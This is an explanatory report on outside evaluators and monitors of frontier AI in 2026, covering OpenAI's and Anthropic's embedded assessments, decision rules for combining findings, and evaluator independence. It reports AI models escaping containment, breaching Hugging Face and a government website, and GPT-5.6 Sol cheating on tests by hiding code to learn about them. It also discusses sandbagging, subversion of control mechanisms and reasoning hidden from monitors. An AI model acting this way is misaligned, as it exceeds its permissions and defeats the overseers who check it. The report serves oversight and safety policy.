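# Independence and redundancy among third-party AI evaluators and monitors

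## Who evaluates and monitors AI systems from outside

In third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI system tests the system or examines the company's safety practices. *Developers*, the companies that build the most capable models, also run their own safety tests. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A *third-party evaluator* adds methods that the in-house team did not think of, knowledge that it may lack (virology, for instance) and a verdict from someone who is not selling the product. A *monitor* is a person, an organisation or an automated system that watches an AI system in use and flags harmful behaviour.

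Until the summer of 2026, outside evaluation and monitoring of AI systems was a small specialist trade. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to bring outsiders into their offices, and OpenAI had signed up four organisations at once. This raises two questions familiar to auditors and safety engineers: do several checkers miss less than one, and are they harder for the company to win over?

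### What an outside evaluation consists of

A capability test measures what a model can do in an area such as biology, hacking, or working unattended on a long software task. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A high score does not settle whether a release is safe, so the developer usually then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes this procedure in its report on third-party assessments.

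To measure a model's capability properly, evaluators often need a version that answers everything, since a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. They must also account for *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance when it detects a test. When METR, a research non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, although the review also caught many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI a checklist of questions to make sure that the set-up had not made the results misleading, so its confidence depended partly on the developer's own answers.

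In a test of safeguards, the evaluator acts as an attacker. It might try prompts that bypass the safety training, long conversations that gradually weaken the model's refusals, or chemical names in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams might miss new methods of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release, when far more people are trying. This is a fair reason to want a second team, provided it tries different methods.

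An evaluator can also examine the developer's evidence instead of producing its own. It may re-run selected tests to see whether the results match. It may ask whether a test measures what it should, since a quiz about pathogens could measure the ability to build a weapon or just general microbiology. Or it may read the developer's risk report and check whether the test results support the conclusion that the model is safe enough. OpenAI asked for a review of this kind when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a review because few organisations outside the major laboratories could have run its experiment, which involved retraining the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The reviewers' comments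 led to changes in the procedure. However, reviewers who don't run a test themselves cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran it, so a review is a weaker check than a full second test.

METR combined several of these methods in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the industry instead of a single release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

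Outside evaluators can also investigate incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to write a post-mortem on how its models had escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR said it took no payment for the work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

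Ongoing monitoring is the least developed part of outsiders' work. A pre-release test examines a model at one moment, but worrying behaviour may appear months later or in a setting that nobody tested. OpenAI owns the systems that monitor its models, and outsiders check whether they work. Apollo Research, for example, is to assess whether the company's existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists this among the jobs in OpenAI's new programme of *embedded assessments*, evaluations in which outsiders work inside the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI first spoke of giving such outsiders nearly the same access as employees, but OpenAI's assessors receive only some of the internal resources that its researchers use.

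### One release, from agreement to published finding

SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. SecureBio's experience and the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 show how an outside evaluation works.

Before an assessment begins, OpenAI's assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company offers all of them compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline the money. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. The parties also agree on the assessment's scope and length. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for Astra.

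For earlier releases, OpenAI gave outside testers access to an early version of the model over a secure connection. Testers working on biology and cybersecurity received it both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning.

SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and had four business days (six calendar days) for testing instead of the agreed five. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

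The results go to the developer, which may fix a problem and test again. The developer alone then decides whether to release the system. NPR found no law requiring developers to use outside evaluators; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

In the last step, publication, developers usually summarise outside findings in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model, and evaluators may publish a fuller account themselves. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require the evaluator to submit its text for the company's written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days was part of the AEF-1 procedure, in which evaluators answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. METR negotiated different terms for the Frontier Risk Report.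 It gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to the posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

### The organisations that do the work

The field has "a few dozens" of organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman has an interest in the sector's growth because he runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators. Still, nobody seems to put the number much higher. Most of the specialist evaluators are non-profits.

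METR is the best known of them. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to its latest tax filing. Commitments are promises that may cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the increase is still large. Earlier, the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at roughly $17 million. METR's other listed donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It accepts no money from AI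 companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing on their models.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce, a research non-profit, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. SecureBio covers biology, and OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test as one of the outside benchmarks for GPT-5.

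Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular, a security company, published an assessment of GPT-5. Goodfire analyses models during training runs, but its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it helps the company as much as it checks it. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and Anthropic is paying for the work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Vals AI, which measures how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that such businesses appeal to some White House officials and AI executives, who consider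 the safety groups too close to the top AI companies. However, larger firms do not necessarily evaluate models more thoroughly. Booz Allen's own head of AI complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

Governments also have testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls their work on models excellent. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that has had binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI since August 2026. It pays METR for technical advice.

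The government institutes also test together, but a joint report that names ten institutes can represent far fewer than ten separate tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record that it ran a model.

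### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face was the turning point. Further admissions followed, including that OpenAI's agents had intruded into an Australian government website. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord does not specify who should pay the evaluators or what they may see.

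Anthropic started by naming one firm and opening talks with METR and other non-profits, while OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Critics immediately said that the access fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees with them but praises the choice of partners. How much the evaluators may publish was also in dispute through the autumn, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

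California's governor has signed two bills that involve *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which are bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to verify AI systems against set criteria. A bill in the US Congress has a similar provision. If these schemes grow, someone will have to decide how many IVOs a developer needs and how separate they must be.

### Two hopes, and the terms for testing them

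The first hope is that several evaluators will be less likely to all miss the same danger. If SecureBio overlooks one in a four-day test, another team with other methods may find it. The second hope is that having several evaluators will protect against *capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. A developer that can win over one evaluator with access, contracts or friendly relations should have more trouble winning over four.

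Whether either hope is reasonable depends on how the work is arranged. Under *divided work*, different providers examine different risks, and each risk is examined once. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have separate assignments like this. In a *duplicate check*, two or more providers examine the same risk separately. This requires a *decision rule* for combining their findings into one decision, such as stopping release if any provider raises an alarm. A *stand-by provider* has a contract and security clearance in advance, so that it can take over if another provider fails or withdraws.

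A second evaluator helps less if it tends to miss the same problems as the first. In a *correlated failure*, several checks fail on the same case more often than they would by chance. The reason may be a *common cause*, which is a single fault that makes them fail together. For example, two evaluators might rely on the same flawed set of questions or use the same AI model to grade the answers.

Having several evaluators can also make *evaluator shopping* easier, where a developer chooses the evaluator whose findings suit it best or publishes only that evaluator's findings. Independence from the developer gives some protection against this. Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent if its evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able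 to run and repeat their tests, and to sustain their work over time.

Evaluators can each meet that definition and still depend on each other or on the same people. *Shared control* exists where one owner, funder, supplier or client can influence several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve evaluation groups. In a sharply critical essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the same people recur on these groups' boards and that much of the groups' money comes from the same philanthropic movement.

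## Dividing the work, duplicating it, and keeping a replacement ready

A developer that uses several evaluators can split the work among them, have them repeat one another's work, or keep some in reserve. Each arrangement protects against a different failure. The number of evaluators doesn't show which arrangement a developer has chosen, and divided work is easily mistaken for duplicate checks.

### What each arrangement protects against

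When evaluators divide the work, each risk has exactly one outside evaluator. The main benefit is expertise, since a team that understands viruses may be poor at spotting deception in a model's reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving several organisations when the work requires a wider range of skills.

Suppose a general-purpose firm would miss a serious problem 20% of the time in each of four risk areas, while a specialist would miss it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, replacing the firm with four specialists, one for each area, cuts the chance of at least one miss from 59% to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). That is still very high, and because no other outsider looks at any of the four areas, a problem that a specialist misses will probably go unnoticed.

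The developer's own tests do provide a second check. OpenAI describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. If the in-house team misses 20% of problems and the specialist misses 10%, both miss the same problem 2% of the time, and the chance of at least one such miss across the four areas is about 8%. However, this calculation treats the developer as a reliable judge of its own product, and outsiders are brought in partly because many people doubt that.

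Division also limits the damage one bad provider can do. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of being incompetent or under the developer's influence. If one provider covers all four risks, there is a 5% chance that all four findings are worthless. If four providers cover one risk each and fail independently, that chance falls to about one in 160,000, but the chance that at least one finding is worthless rises to 19%. The average number of worthless findings is the same in both cases. Division is therefore better if a disaster would require several safeguards to fail, but worse if a single unchecked risk is enough to cause one.

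In a duplicate check, two or more providers answer the same question about the same model, and none sees the others' results before finishing. This protects against honest misses. If two providers each miss a problem 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Duplicating all four checks would then cut the chance of at least one miss from 34% to 4%, but it takes eight assignments instead of four. A developer that can hire only one extra evaluator would cut the chance to 28%, so it should use that evaluator on the risk with the worst consequences. In practice the gains are smaller, because evaluators tend to find the same problems difficult.

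A stand-by provider protects against a missing check if the original evaluator withdraws in a dispute, runs out of staff or loses its security clearance. It doesn't make the original evaluator's work more accurate. Having a stand-by ready saves time, which matters when the whole test lasts a working week, as SecureBio's did. A replacement that still had to negotiate a confidentiality agreement would arrive after the release. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that investigators can respond to incidents faster if they already know the developer's systems and have agreed their access in advance.

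The second provider in a duplicate check can also serve as a stand-by, because it already has access. But if the first provider drops out, the developer is left with only one check.

### Turning several findings into one decision

When several providers examine the same risk, they may disagree, so someone has to decide beforehand how many alarms should stop a release. The table shows the consequences of each choice for three independent evaluators, each of which raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones.

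| Rule for stopping a release | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator working alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three raise an alarm | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Under the any-alarm rule, a safe model gets through only if all three evaluators clear it, which happens 85.7% of the time (0.95³). The other 14.3% of safe models trigger false alarms. A majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single evaluator. A unanimous rule blocks a model only if all three evaluators object, so a single miss lets a dangerous model through. A developer using this rule would release nearly three times as many dangerous models as one that hired a single evaluator.

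The choice between the any-alarm and majority rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the any-alarm rule would stop about 135 safe models and the majority rule about 7, but the any-alarm rule would also catch 1.35 more dangerous models on average. The any-alarm rule is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model is at least 95 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That condition seems easy to meet when the danger is that a model could help someone start a pandemic, but the majority rule makes more sense when the danger is that a model flatters its users too readily.

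Letting any alarm trigger a re-test, instead of stopping the release, is worse than the majority rule if a fourth evaluator of the same quality does the re-test and has the final say. The share of dangerous models that get through then returns to about 10%, more than three times the share under the majority rule, while the false-alarm rate is 0.7% under both. Current practice looks similar in that the developer has the final say, so its own judgement limits how much outside alarms can achieve.

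When evaluators divide the work, each reports on a different risk, so a majority vote isn't possible. The only sensible rule is to count any alarm. With four evaluators, a completely safe model would then set off at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Dividing the work therefore leads to the false alarms of the any-alarm rule without its very low miss rate.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 mostly divide the work among organisations rather than duplicate it. The company's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, gives "diverse expertise and approaches" as the reason for using several organisations.

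Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model undermining the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or its successors. The team will investigate whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

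For this, Apollo gets code, datasets, intermediate versions of models, and results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

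Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

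METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within the run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, is only provisionally agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

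Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has access to a handful of models (including at least one that only OpenAI uses), the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts and safety documents. It can request more, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

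Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. This is a useful safeguard because someone other than the assessed staff will see the findings withheld from the public. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with an assessment that lasts about eight weeks and has broader access.

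Goodfire hardly counts as a fourth outside check, since it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will study the inner workings of models during training and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and he notes a report that OpenAI considered buying the company.

The publication terms are at least better than they were in the summer, because Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

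### Where the remits overlap, and what they leave out

| Subject | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether it encourages subversion | Misaligned behaviour in the largest run | – | Finding and fixing undesired behaviour |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Whether strong tests bring out subversion | Failures the tests may have missed | Quality and coverage of the tests | – |
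| Internal use and monitoring | Whether subversion occurs and is detectable | Failures the monitors may have missed; wider review provisional | – | – |

The overlap between Apollo's and METR's work is the closest thing to a duplicate check. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, has said that the assessors have the company's largest training run, apparently the same run that METR is studying. Subversion is one kind of misaligned behaviour, so the two teams could each find it there independently. But their questions differ. METR might find subversive behaviour without asking whether the training rewarded it, and if METR found no problems, that would not answer Apollo's question about internal use. Both teams also rely on OpenAI's records of the run, so a gap in those records could mislead them both.

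METR's work could also test Transluce's. If Transluce judges OpenAI's tests thorough and METR then finds serious behaviour those tests missed, readers will know one verdict needs correcting. This only works if both groups can publish enough detail for others to compare their findings.

When several assessors divide the work, a risk can fall outside all of their remits, which is less likely with a single generalist. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, model alignment, and the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents. OpenAI's programme covers alignment well and monitoring in part. None of the four main assignments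 is a review of security controls and permissions, although the Hugging Face breach began with models getting past such restrictions.

There is no visible provision for a replacement either. The protocols that OpenAI published with the agreements have headings for scope, on-site security, disputes, staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for replacing an assessor or combining the four sets of findings into a decision. METR would be especially difficult to replace. It carried out the first embedded assessment, in which one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking some of the company's monitoring systems. It also took part in both of the summer's projects at OpenAI.

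### The dispute over access

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI has not provided it in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

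Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, they believe the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access after Altman made his promise.

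OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking the relevant safety claims. This defence is partly fair, since an evaluator reviewing a set of tests may not need every Slack channel. Charnock and colleagues propose a more exact standard than "employee-like". They say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and the developer should give a specific reason for each refusal. OpenAI's programme also falls short of this standard, at least on contact with staff.

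In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the entire scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result.

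Such a result would expose the weakness of dividing the work, because no one else is assigned all four of Apollo's questions and METR's overlapping assignment would fill only part of the gap. OpenAI would also have to decide how to treat an inconclusive finding. If such a finding counts as no alarm, a developer can pass an assessment by restricting the assessment. A sound decision rule would treat an inconclusive result on a serious risk as if the check had not been done, and would require another attempt before release.

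### When two teams look at the same thing

Adan and colleagues found that in the joint exercises of the international network of AI institutes, the lead institutes ran the models, while members such as Kenya contributed tasks and translations. These contributions are valuable, particularly for languages that developers neglect, but they divide the work rather than duplicate it. Duplication would require a second institute to run the same test.

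Institutes that do repeat a test can get different scores for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is. *Best Practice*, the guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between producing a model's answers and scoring them. The prompt's format and the model's settings affect the answers. A prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is, so a team that spends longer finding the right prompts can report a higher score for the same model. A grader, often another language model, then scores the answers, and different institutes' graders may use different scoring guides.

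The guidance therefore tells evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing results. It allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members also agree evaluations should in principle be repeatable, with enough detail reported for others to replicate the results.

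This makes scores easier to compare, but it can defeat the purpose of a second evaluation. If two institutes share a grader that marks dangerous answers as harmless, both will miss the danger and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Each institute would do better to run its own test first and then repeat the other's. The separate tests would show whether the conclusion depends on one team's choice of questions, and the repeats would show whether an original score was a fluke.

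The guidance also covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Much of the work at OpenAI involves the last kind of test, so a second team trying to reproduce Apollo's findings would have far fewer agreed methods to follow.

The developers OpenAI and Anthropic provided a clearer case of duplication in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models, on topics such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), hallucination and scheming. OpenAI explained that each company used its own internal tests, so each model was tested on questions that its developer had not chosen. However, the models were already public, so no finding could have stopped their release. The testers were also competitors, who might be tempted to exaggerate a rival's faults or to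 go easy on a rival that was about to publish a report on them.

OpenAI and METR both investigated the Hugging Face breach, which is another kind of duplicate check. OpenAI published its own account, and on 26 August 2026 METR published a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI initially gave the three outside investigators, one of them from Redwood, two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

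Six days was very little time to investigate an incident on that scale. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

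The outside report was still useful because OpenAI had an interest in how the public understood the breach, and three people without that interest could challenge its interpretation of the evidence. They were much less able to discover missing evidence. If OpenAI's systems had failed to record something the agents did, neither the company nor the three outsiders would have found it in the logs. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records of the attack, and comparing OpenAI's logs with those records would have been a better test of whether the logs were complete.

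## Independence from the developer

A second evaluator adds little protection if the developer can influence both of them. Most outside evaluators call themselves independent, but a developer can influence an evaluation in several ways, and preventing one does not prevent the others. METR, for example, takes no payment for assessing OpenAI's models, yet in June 2026 it needed OpenAI's approval to publish one of its assessments.

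### Eight things to check

An evaluator's independence depends partly on four terms of its work: who selects it, who decides what it will examine, who grants access to models, documents and staff, and who can block publication. A developer that controls these terms can limit what even an honest and well-funded evaluator finds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. Control over publication is the hardest to notice, because readers can't see a finding that a developer has blocked.

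The other four are ties that give the evaluator a stake in the result: who pays it, who owns it, what other business it does with the developer, and whether its staff used to work there or hold shares in it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how such ties arise. An evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. It may hire technical staff from AI companies who still own shares in them, since employees usually have to wait before they can sell. Its staff may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing, which gives them a reason not to upset it.

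An unpaid evaluator can still be working on the developer's terms, though public debate tends to concentrate on payment. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer opts in to them or commissions and pays for them. The developer controls the terms in both cases.

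Even a government evaluator can depend on a developer, or on another government, for access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and sells nothing to Anthropic, but Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Trump administration also blocked American developers from giving the institute early access to their models until 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

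Three arrangements from 2026 had quite different strengths and weaknesses:

| | METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | METR inside Anthropic | Accenture inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who let the evaluator in | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | METR, from donations | Anthropic |
| Access | Models, raw reasoning and written answers | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Promised to be like an employee's, but more limited so far |
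| Publication | OpenAI could block some conclusions | Anthropic can redact but has no veto | More limited than METR's rights |
| Other business with the developer | Free use of models | Free use of models | A large commercial partnership |

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

Unlike a paid consultancy, METR refuses payment. But developers including OpenAI and Anthropic give it model access and tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for), according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer could make METR's work harder by withdrawing access, and METR would have no easy substitute for a model that nobody else can use.

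For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post.

METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It could also publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

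A right of approval matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation, and this evidence was unusually open to it. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. The result was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

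METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous would prefer readers to see only the first. Nothing suggests that OpenAI asked METR to leave out the other two, but a company that can delay a report is well placed to make such a request.

METR also relied on OpenAI for part of its evidence. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It was also reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught incidents of misbehaviour and that the company had reported them. These inferences are reasonable, but only as reliable as OpenAI's reporting. METR acknowledged that checking whether models are learning to evade the monitors would require deep access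 to internal systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. On this view, every outside evaluator still depends on the developer for some of its information, no matter how good its contract is.

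The terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation were weaker than those METR had obtained a month earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Backlist, OpenAI and the other developers had no editorial control over that report. The report also opens with a statement that, except where noted, none of the companies' redactions removed information important to its conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because readers who can't see the missing evidence at least learn whether it mattered.

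The same evaluator assessed the same developer under different terms within weeks, so it makes more sense to judge the independence of each evaluation than that of the organisation as a whole.

METR defends the June arrangement by arguing that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and that reviewing a report for accidental leaks is reasonable. It also preferred to try out methods before taking on the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is a good argument for letting a developer remove secrets, but it doesn't justify a right to block conclusions. METR's October arrangement with Anthropic shows that a developer can protect its secrets without that right.

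### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

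Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give them, and they need its approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more access and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier, which only METR has reached, offers similar publication rights and near-employee access.

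METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Infobae quotes Anthropic as telling its staff that they can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

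These terms are much better than the ones METR had in June. If Anthropic interpreted a category too broadly to hide an embarrassing finding, METR could say so publicly, and the accusation might damage Anthropic more than the finding would. The arrangement depends on METR being willing to accuse a company whose offices it is working in.

The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less, and an evaluator would need to know about the change.

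Anthropic has also separated the six from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from fully checking its conclusions against the evidence.

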